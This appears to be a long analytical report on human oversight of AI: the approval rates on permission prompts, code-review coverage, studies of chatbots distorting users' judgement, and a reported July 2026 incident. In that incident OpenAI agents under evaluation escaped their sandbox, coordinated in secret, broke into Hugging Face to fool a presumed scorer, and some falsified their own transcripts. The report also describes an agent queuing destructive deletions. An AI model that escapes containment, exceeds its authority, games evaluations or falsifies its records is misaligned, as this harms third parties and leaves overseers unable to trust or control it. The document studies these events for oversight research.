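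Anthropic paid for an experiment to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

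Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check it had built to replace the prompts. The check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six of the commands the check allowed, which leaves 110 that got past both.

This is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but weaker evidence of how often programmers miss one on their own computers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline over a session, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even the early figure of 17% is very low, which suggests that showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them attentive.

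Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It claims that the check did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Besides the experiment, it compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

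Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests. Outside firms did some of the testing. After improvements, the check missed 7% of one set of artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

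The change could reduce human oversight even if the company's claim is true. Many users were already bypassing manual approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. An automatic check may well prevent more damage than manual approval that is so often bypassed. But it replaces a person's judgement with another AI system's, and users who no longer see the commands have less chance to learn what their agent normally does.

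The August change created a natural experiment because Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer. Researchers could compare how often the two groups interrupted the agent, or later reverted its work, before and after 14 August, but so far only Anthropic has the logs to do this.

### A company that doubled its output

Oversight of pull requests can weaken even if no reviewer becomes less careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

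The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.46. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

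The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages hide how much reviewing people still did. Starting from 100 pull requests, growth of 3.1 times gives roughly these numbers:

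| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they approved almost three times as many without comment, and about nine times as many went ahead without human review. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment doubled. The amount of code outgrew reviewers' roughly fixed capacity for careful reading, and there is little sign that they became lazy.

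This is a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because replacing one hasty reviewer with a careful one would have changed almost nothing. The target rewarded merged pull requests, and thorough reviews delay merges. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage oversight, and at this company an internal target seems to have had the same effect.

It is less clear that the change did any harm. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after an AI-written change, authors opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they may just have been busier.

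These measures would catch a sudden collapse in quality but could miss a slow decline. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Code is reverted only when somebody notices a fault, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues had no direct data on defects or service failures, and they could not tell how hard the code would be to maintain. They warn that problems could build up unnoticed as people examine less of the code.

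The company could still reverse course by lowering the target or assigning more people to review. This would restore oversight of new code, but someone would also have to read the code that nobody had reviewed. The longer the company waits, the more unreviewed code there will be, and the less the people listed as its authors may remember about it.

### Review on GitHub

Outside companies with such targets, estimates of how much review takes place depend heavily on what researchers count as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 58.77%, humans alone reviewed 10.14%, and both reviewed 31.1%. The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but its table gives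 31.1%, which matches its count of 4,034 pull requests.

Across all projects, humans visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of the agents' pull requests. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The 16% figure may therefore reflect how little review projects record in general.

About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of human comments on other people's work. The commenter may have read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, or may only have seen that a test had failed. Duma and colleagues therefore do not treat their findings as proof of reduced oversight.

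They also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. A count based on human comments would have put the share without human review at 61% before the mandate, when the real figure was 11%. On GitHub, a maintainer may also read a change and merge it without leaving a record of the review.

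Tracking the same reviewers over time is more informative than a single total. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

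Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better agents would produce the same pattern, because good code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. The agents received updates that year, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. An approval rate of 37% is also far below 100%, and 28% of the reviewers approved less often over time.

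A follow-up on the same reviewers makes habituation look somewhat weaker. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether people's comments became less informative, using four measures that included how varied the vocabulary was and how often a comment referred to specific code or asked for an action. None declined significantly, so people who still commented seem to have written much the same kind of comment as before. These measures can't show how carefully anyone read the code they approved without commenting.

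More recent data suggest that a larger share of agent pull requests now get human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards about 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. This need not contradict the finding that individual reviewers commented less. People may be reviewing more pull requests but spending less time on each, and the data on individual reviewers end about when the improvement begins.

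Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human code if she counts as an independent reviewer, since she didn't write the code, and less often if she counts as an author checking her own work. She knows what she asked for, which helps her spot a misunderstanding, but she may share the agent's mistaken assumption if it came from her instructions.

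Public projects also have no executive demanding twice as many merges, and their maintainers can ignore or reject work they have no time to read. This might explain why their coverage of agents' work improved while the company's fell, but no study has tested that explanation.

### Anthropic's own use of Claude

Companies that develop AI also use it, including to build their next models. They are therefore deployment sites, like hospitals or welfare offices, but the stakes are higher because a fault they overlook may reach everyone who uses the product.

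In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show who chose the tasks, who reviewed the results, or whether the code was important or routine. It isn't exceptional, since agents wrote about 90% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company by the end of their study, according to the company's own labels.

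A second figure is more relevant to human control. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, in which Claude does the work under human supervision. Claude can therefore lead a project while people keep the authority to stop it. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings.

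The share could also rise without people giving up any projects. Suppose that researchers lead 100 projects, and Claude makes it practical to run 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude then leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, and people still lead 100. If Claude instead takes over 26 of the original 100, its share is also 26%, but people lead only 74. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns the second case, and the percentage alone doesn't show which case has occurred.

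Anthropic has published less about how its staff supervise this work. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times staff intervened in an internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent having improved, but Claude itself judged whether tasks succeeded. The automatic check is now the default for all internal use of Claude Code.

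Anthropic describes three incidents in which the check stopped one of its own agents. In the most serious, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of computing infrastructure, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran. These are successes that the company selected, and they can't show how many harmful actions it missed. (OpenAI's agents did act outside their authorisation in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face.)

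Anthropic has thus handed Claude some of the oversight and also some of the work of measuring it. When its researchers manually checked Claude's classifications for the autonomy study, Claude was almost always right that an action had no human involved, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The published figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds. To correct them, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic from doing this with its customers' transcripts, but it could presumably ask its own staff for permission to read theirs.

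## Personal decisions: people who ask chatbots what to do

Personal decisions can't be checked the way code can be tested or a missed polyp may be found at the next examination. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband can't look up the right answer afterwards, and no colleague reviews the advice. Two groups of researchers have studied whether people are giving up their own judgement in such matters. One had AI models rate the text of 1.5 million conversations and found a small share in which people seemed to hand over their judgement. The other talked to chatbot users in their homes and found people who felt that chatbots gave them more control over their lives.

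People commonly ask chatbots for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health (27%) and careers (26%) made up over half of these requests, followed by relationships (12%) and money (11%). About a fifth of the people mentioned having looked for help elsewhere, and some told Claude they couldn't find or afford a professional. Most of those who asked may have listened to the advice and then made up their own minds, as people do with advice from friends.

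### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud tried to distinguish ordinary advice from disempowerment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions go against her values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or, if she knows the facts and what she values but is short of time, she might have the chatbot write her comment to the planners, which distorts her action if the comment misstates her position.

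This definition is about what happens to people in a particular situation, not about their abilities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she isn't disempowered in this sense. The person with the forest comment is disempowered, even though she could have written it herself. The study therefore doesn't measure the deskilling that researchers looked for in endoscopists. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Douglas and Duvenaud helped write, makes an argument about whole societies. This study is narrower, partly because privacy restrictions limited the team to one conversation at a time.

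The team also looked for four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely. Authority projection means treating the chatbot's judgement as superior to one's own. Attachment means a strong emotional bond with it, and reliance means needing it to get through the day. Vulnerability covers circumstances such as bereavement or a mental health crisis.

### How the models rated conversations

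The conversations came from users of Anthropic's consumer chatbot during one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical help, which left about 110,000, or 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion and amplifying factor. For value judgements, a conversation was mild if the user occasionally asked for the chatbot's opinion but made the final judgement. It was moderate if the chatbot became the judge of right and wrong, for instance when a user asked to be told whether she was a good person, and severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot.

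To protect privacy, the researchers read model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves. In one group, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. The chatbot gave them the exact words and emojis to send and told them to wait three or four hours before replying.

Anthropic's own account of the study puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements at 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. For beliefs, that works out per million conversations as:

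1,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 770

The same conversion for every level gives these approximate figures. One conversation can appear in more than one row.

| Potential distortion | Mild, per million | Moderate, per million | Severe, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 16,700 | 4,100 | 770 |
| Value judgements | 14,300 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Actions | 21,300 | 8,800 | 170 |

The later Anthropic study found about 60,000 requests for personal guidance per million conversations. Even if every severe case in the last row were such a request, severe cases would make up only about 1 in 350 requests for guidance. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different months and definitions. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

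The figures for severe cases depend heavily on how accurately Opus rated the conversations. To check this, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

One reader who replied to *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's announcement of the study on the forum LessWrong, suspected that false alarms alone could exceed such low rates. The reader expected to misread a harmless conversation as deeply manipulative more than once in a thousand times. The 96% figure is some reassurance, because a harmless conversation rated severe would be wrong by three levels. But errors of one level could still change the total considerably. There were about 4,100 moderate cases of belief distortion per million conversations. If Opus had rated one in ten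 of these as severe by mistake, they would account for 410 of the 770 severe cases. It could also have rated some severe cases as moderate, and 50 conversations are too few to tell which error was more common.

The same reader also asked what rate to expect from a person. The reader thought that someone who advised 10,000 people and undermined the ability to reason in fewer than ten of them would be doing rather well. No one has rated human advisers, such as relatives or priests, on the same scales, so we can't tell whether Claude does better or worse than they do.

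### What the text leaves out

All these rates are for *potential* disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls her access to medicine and much of what she understands about her illness, so he could disempower her, but whether he does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. Similarly, Opus could read a complete break-up message that Claude had written for a user, but it usually couldn't determine whether she sent it, rewrote it or decided not to send it.

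The researchers searched for signs that people had acted. They found evidence of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of regretted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but there may also be false alarms, because the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the rating on.

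A transcript also can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Her best friend might have called the boyfriend toxic just as confidently and on as little evidence. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic acknowledges that it could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

The team examined each conversation in isolation, so it could also miss people who delegate many small decisions. Suppose a man asks in separate chats what to eat, how to answer his landlord and whether to apologise to his brother. Each chat looks harmless, but together they might show that he seldom decides anything alone. The severe rating for actions is meant for people who outsource many decisions in different parts of their lives.

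Harm is hard to infer from text, even when people have reported it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chats from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers listed the behaviours that occurred in these chats but warned against using the list to identify delusional conversations, since several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary ones. They had few details about the participants' health and no official diagnoses.

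Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, because they ask for verdicts and scripts and rarely object to what they get. The transcripts show users behaving this way, but it is less clear whether a person in the middle of a crisis, with nobody else to ask, gives up her judgement voluntarily. The description also suits Anthropic, because it places part of the responsibility on the customer. However, Anthropic also faults Claude for going along with such requests when it could have redirected them.

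### High ratings and a rising trend

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also sends its text to Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction would therefore miss the most common severe problem in the study.

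Companies use human preferences to train chatbots, so if people prefer disempowering answers, training could make those answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. This test suggests that training on preferences would neither cause the problem nor fix it, though the researchers found their grading of the answers noisy.

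The mix of models also changes quickly. When users asked about relationships in Anthropic's later stress tests, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered them or gave in to them about half as often as its predecessor did. The December 2025 rates may already be out of date.

To look for changes over time, the team rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The argument for a slow loss of control depends on a trend, and this is the study's only evidence of one, but the researchers can't explain it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took months, so the new models can't be the whole cause. People submitted more conversations on risky topics, but the rates within those topics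 rose too. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot.

They may also have changed what they send in. Suppose that in one month people submit 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 30 show disempowerment potential. That is a rate of 3%. Then a better model reduces the complaints to 100, and everything else stays the same:

30 ÷ 600 = 5%

With these invented numbers, the rate has risen by two-thirds even though people ask for advice the same way as before. Anthropic does list this among the possible causes.

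### When the advice is good

The reader who worried about false alarms also raised nearly the opposite concern, that a chatbot might give good advice that slowly weakens the user's habit of deciding for themselves. Such cases might even be the majority. The study's ratings would mostly miss them, because under Sharma and colleagues' definition nothing has gone wrong if the advice is accurate and fits the user's values.

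*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author asked a phone where to eat, got a good meal, and later that week could not clearly tell which decisions they had made and which they had only approved. The post proposes that each time advice works out, the assistant seems more reliable and one's own judgement seems less worth the effort. The person then delegates more and practises less, which gives them still more reason to delegate the next time.

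The author mostly accepts the obvious objection that people have always delegated in this way. Few drivers miss reading paper maps, and someone who no longer agonises over dinner may have more energy for important choices. But the author replies that a map takes over one task, whereas a general assistant can take over deciding what to do, which is most of what we mean by judgement. People also learn to distrust a bad map when it leads them to the wrong town, while a good assistant seldom fails so noticeably. The author puts the chance that the loop is real at around 80%, and the chance that it adds up to meaningful long-term disempowerment at perhaps 40%. Both estimates are based largely on one person's observations of their own habits.

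Another reader asked why the study excluded coding help. The exclusion makes sense under the study's definition, because losing a technical skill need not affect anyone's beliefs or values. But anyone more worried about people losing the habit of thinking for themselves would want to include programmers.

### Daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues asked people what using a chatbot was like. They studied 51 people aged 18 to 65 between April and July 2025, 18 of them in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. Market research firms recruited the main participants, all daily chatbot users, through channels such as online advertisements. These participants then brought in friends or relatives, at least some of whom seem to be counted in the 51. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40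 of the 51.

The main participants first recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and many opened their recent chats and talked the researchers through them. Four participants in each city also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, so the researchers could compare what people said about themselves with what someone close to them had noticed. They later interviewed 12 people again by video and asked them to respond to the team's early interpretations.

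Participants most often said they felt more able to shape their own lives. They said chatbots helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, manage their feelings and deal with other people. A flight attendant in Germany credited AI with helping her become a DJ. Fewer participants felt better able to deal with institutions, though one father in Singapore said he could now judge whether the clinicians treating his autistic son knew their job.

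These feelings seemed to outweigh even serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner (all names are pseudonyms), had a chatbot prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had also helped her leave a religious cult, which mattered more to her than one missed deadline. A medical student who was given a made-up figure when he asked about an investment said this couldn't break his trust in the chatbot because he had never trusted it.

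Beacock and colleagues' participants noticed errors but kept using chatbots. This casts doubt on the LessWrong argument's assumption that a bad assistant would annoy people enough to keep them alert. However, the study probably exaggerates how forgiving people are, because it recruited daily users and so excluded anyone whom a bad error had driven away from chatbots.

Participants worried about AI, but at the time of the interviews they did not plan to change how they used it. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb". Others feared becoming dependent, and most were sceptical about AI's effect on society and felt they had little influence over it.

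The researchers found that circumstances and self-confidence made a large difference. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt cut off from her family. She used a chatbot as a trainer, adviser and "big sister", and said it had transformed her life. Nathan, a teacher with a good circle of friends, used one for lesson plans and administration and felt no great change in himself. People who doubted their own judgement deferred to the chatbot more. One woman repeatedly revised the same emails with its help, then blamed herself for the wasted time.

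The authors work for Google, mostly in its Jigsaw unit, or for the consultancy Gemic, and Google paid for the study. Google sells a chatbot, so it has reason to welcome the finding that users forgive a chatbot's mistakes. But the authors also warn that the gains people feel may be illusory, or may reduce what they can do later.

### The same conversation from two sides

Angela said her chatbot had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' examples of severe potential for distorted values include chatbots that called partners toxic and told users to leave them. Angela's chats might well have received that rating, though she regards them as some of the most empowering of her life.

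Neither method can settle who is right. Opus, reading the chats, would not know whether the manager was abusive. An interviewer relies mainly on Angela's account, and a person whose beliefs a chatbot had distorted would presumably sound just as sure. The high ratings in Anthropic's data and the sense of control that Beacock and colleagues heard about could both reflect that people like what chatbots do for them, but neither finding shows that they are right to like it.

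The two studies point to similar people. Among Claude's users, signs of disempowerment were more common when someone was vulnerable. Among the 51 participants in the other study, those with unpredictable lives used chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. The same person could therefore be among those most at risk and also feel most helped.

Each method also revealed things that the other would have missed. Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations, so they could find patterns that occur once in several thousand, and compare conversations about relationships with those about software. An interviewer would meet few people who believe that a chatbot has confirmed a plot against them, and such people might not let a researcher into their homes. Beacock and colleagues learned why people kept asking and what they thought came of it. They also learned whom the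 chatbot had replaced, which a transcript seldom shows. Angela, for example, said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT".

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, another forum post, recommends combining the two, on the grounds that figures for how much people use AI don't distinguish use that empowers them from use that doesn't. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) did this on a small scale. Participants chatted with an AI companion for a month, and the researchers then interviewed them while gradually revealing how it worked. Having both chats and interviews from the same people lets researchers ask about particular messages, but they would still need to find out what happened after the chats.

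### Following the same people for a year

A longer study could show whether people delegate more over time, and whether they later regret decisions they were happy with at first. The closest existing example is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which studied companionship and well-being. It surveyed the same 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the researchers connect to less contact with other people.

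Even a year of data leaves it uncertain whether chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the effect in both directions. A randomised trial helps only if it randomises how much people use chatbots. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show that the extra use was the cause.

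A study of judgement could ask people to write down what they are inclined to do, and why, before they consult a chatbot. The researchers would record what the chatbot advised and what people did, then ask them some months later whether they would choose the same again. They could then calculate how often advice changes people's minds and whether it does so more often as the year goes on. On randomly chosen days, participants could make minor decisions without the chatbot, which would show whether deciding alone had become harder. However, the LessWrong post's author also writes down his or her own view first, to try to keep the habit of deciding, so this step might prevent the loss the researchers are looking for. Some participants would have to skip it, leaving only interviews and chat logs to show what they had been thinking.

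Dropout would be a larger problem. Only 439 of the Character.AI users, or 37%, completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. If chatbots seriously harm 1% of users in a year, a study that starts with 1,200 people would include about 12 of them, and at the same dropout rate only four or five would answer the final questions. Even fewer might answer, because someone who has cut off her family on a chatbot's advice may not reply to researchers either. A study of this size could detect a small change in the habits of most users. To learn about rare severe cases, researchers would need to start from the logs or from people who come forward.

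## A case of sudden risk: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

An attack in July 2026 gives some reason to think that researchers can study even sudden risks beforehand. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and were active there for about two and a half days. Nobody had told them to. Investigators later had the agents' messages to one another, logs of their actions and much of their written reasoning. No researcher has had records that detailed about the doctors, caseworkers or chatbot users in the earlier cases.

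### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives an agent a known flaw in a program, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to find out the most that the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and they found ways to use that server to reach one another and eventually the internet.

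METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with OpenAI's agreement. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with safeguards on.

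OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day as METR, 26 August. Its chronology begins well before July:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, left requests for a missing file on the package server, where other agents found them and added their own | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
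| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Got back online, set up new message boards and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet | No response reported |
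| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

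On 19 July, an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own servers led the company to discover their role in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials during its own response. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

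The attack was sudden, but the behaviour that led to it had been visible for about two months, and OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it. In this case, there was something to study before the sudden risk materialised.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the attack after it had already lost these coordinators, so we can't tell how well the same defence would have worked a day earlier.

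### Logs, forensics and written reasoning

Hugging Face's security team reconstructed the intrusion from traces on its own systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Such forensic work can establish what an attacker reached and in what order, but investigators have to infer the attacker's purpose. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, because the five customer datasets they opened seemed related to it.

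The message board gave more direct evidence. Agents had posted on it by creating folders on the package server and using the folder names as messages, so OpenAI could give METR a copy. METR sorted the 1.2 million entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

METR also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. This let METR trace a message on the board to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning that came before it. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that had produced each one, and for six more it found a likely author.

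The same check had earlier revealed a much poorer sample. On their first two visits to OpenAI, METR's investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors but succeeded with only three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI succeeded with six. OpenAI then supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts for a third visit. METR learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

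In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. Every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. METR can't rule out more skilful falsification, because it would be harder to find.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, and could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Anthropic's use of Claude to judge how closely people supervise Claude raises a similar problem.

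OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed METR to quote at most thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It says the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions about the draft.

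### What the agents were after

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report says much the same.

METR instead thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how their work would be scored. They hardly needed to steal the flags, because within hours of setting up the main message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many had tasks in which that flaw could not work, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

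OpenAI had never set up such a check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

METR supports this reading with the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol did this sorting, METR had no time to check it carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. "Motive" here means only the purpose that an agent wrote down. Still, the disagreement is fairly narrow, because on either reading the agents were trying to pass a test.

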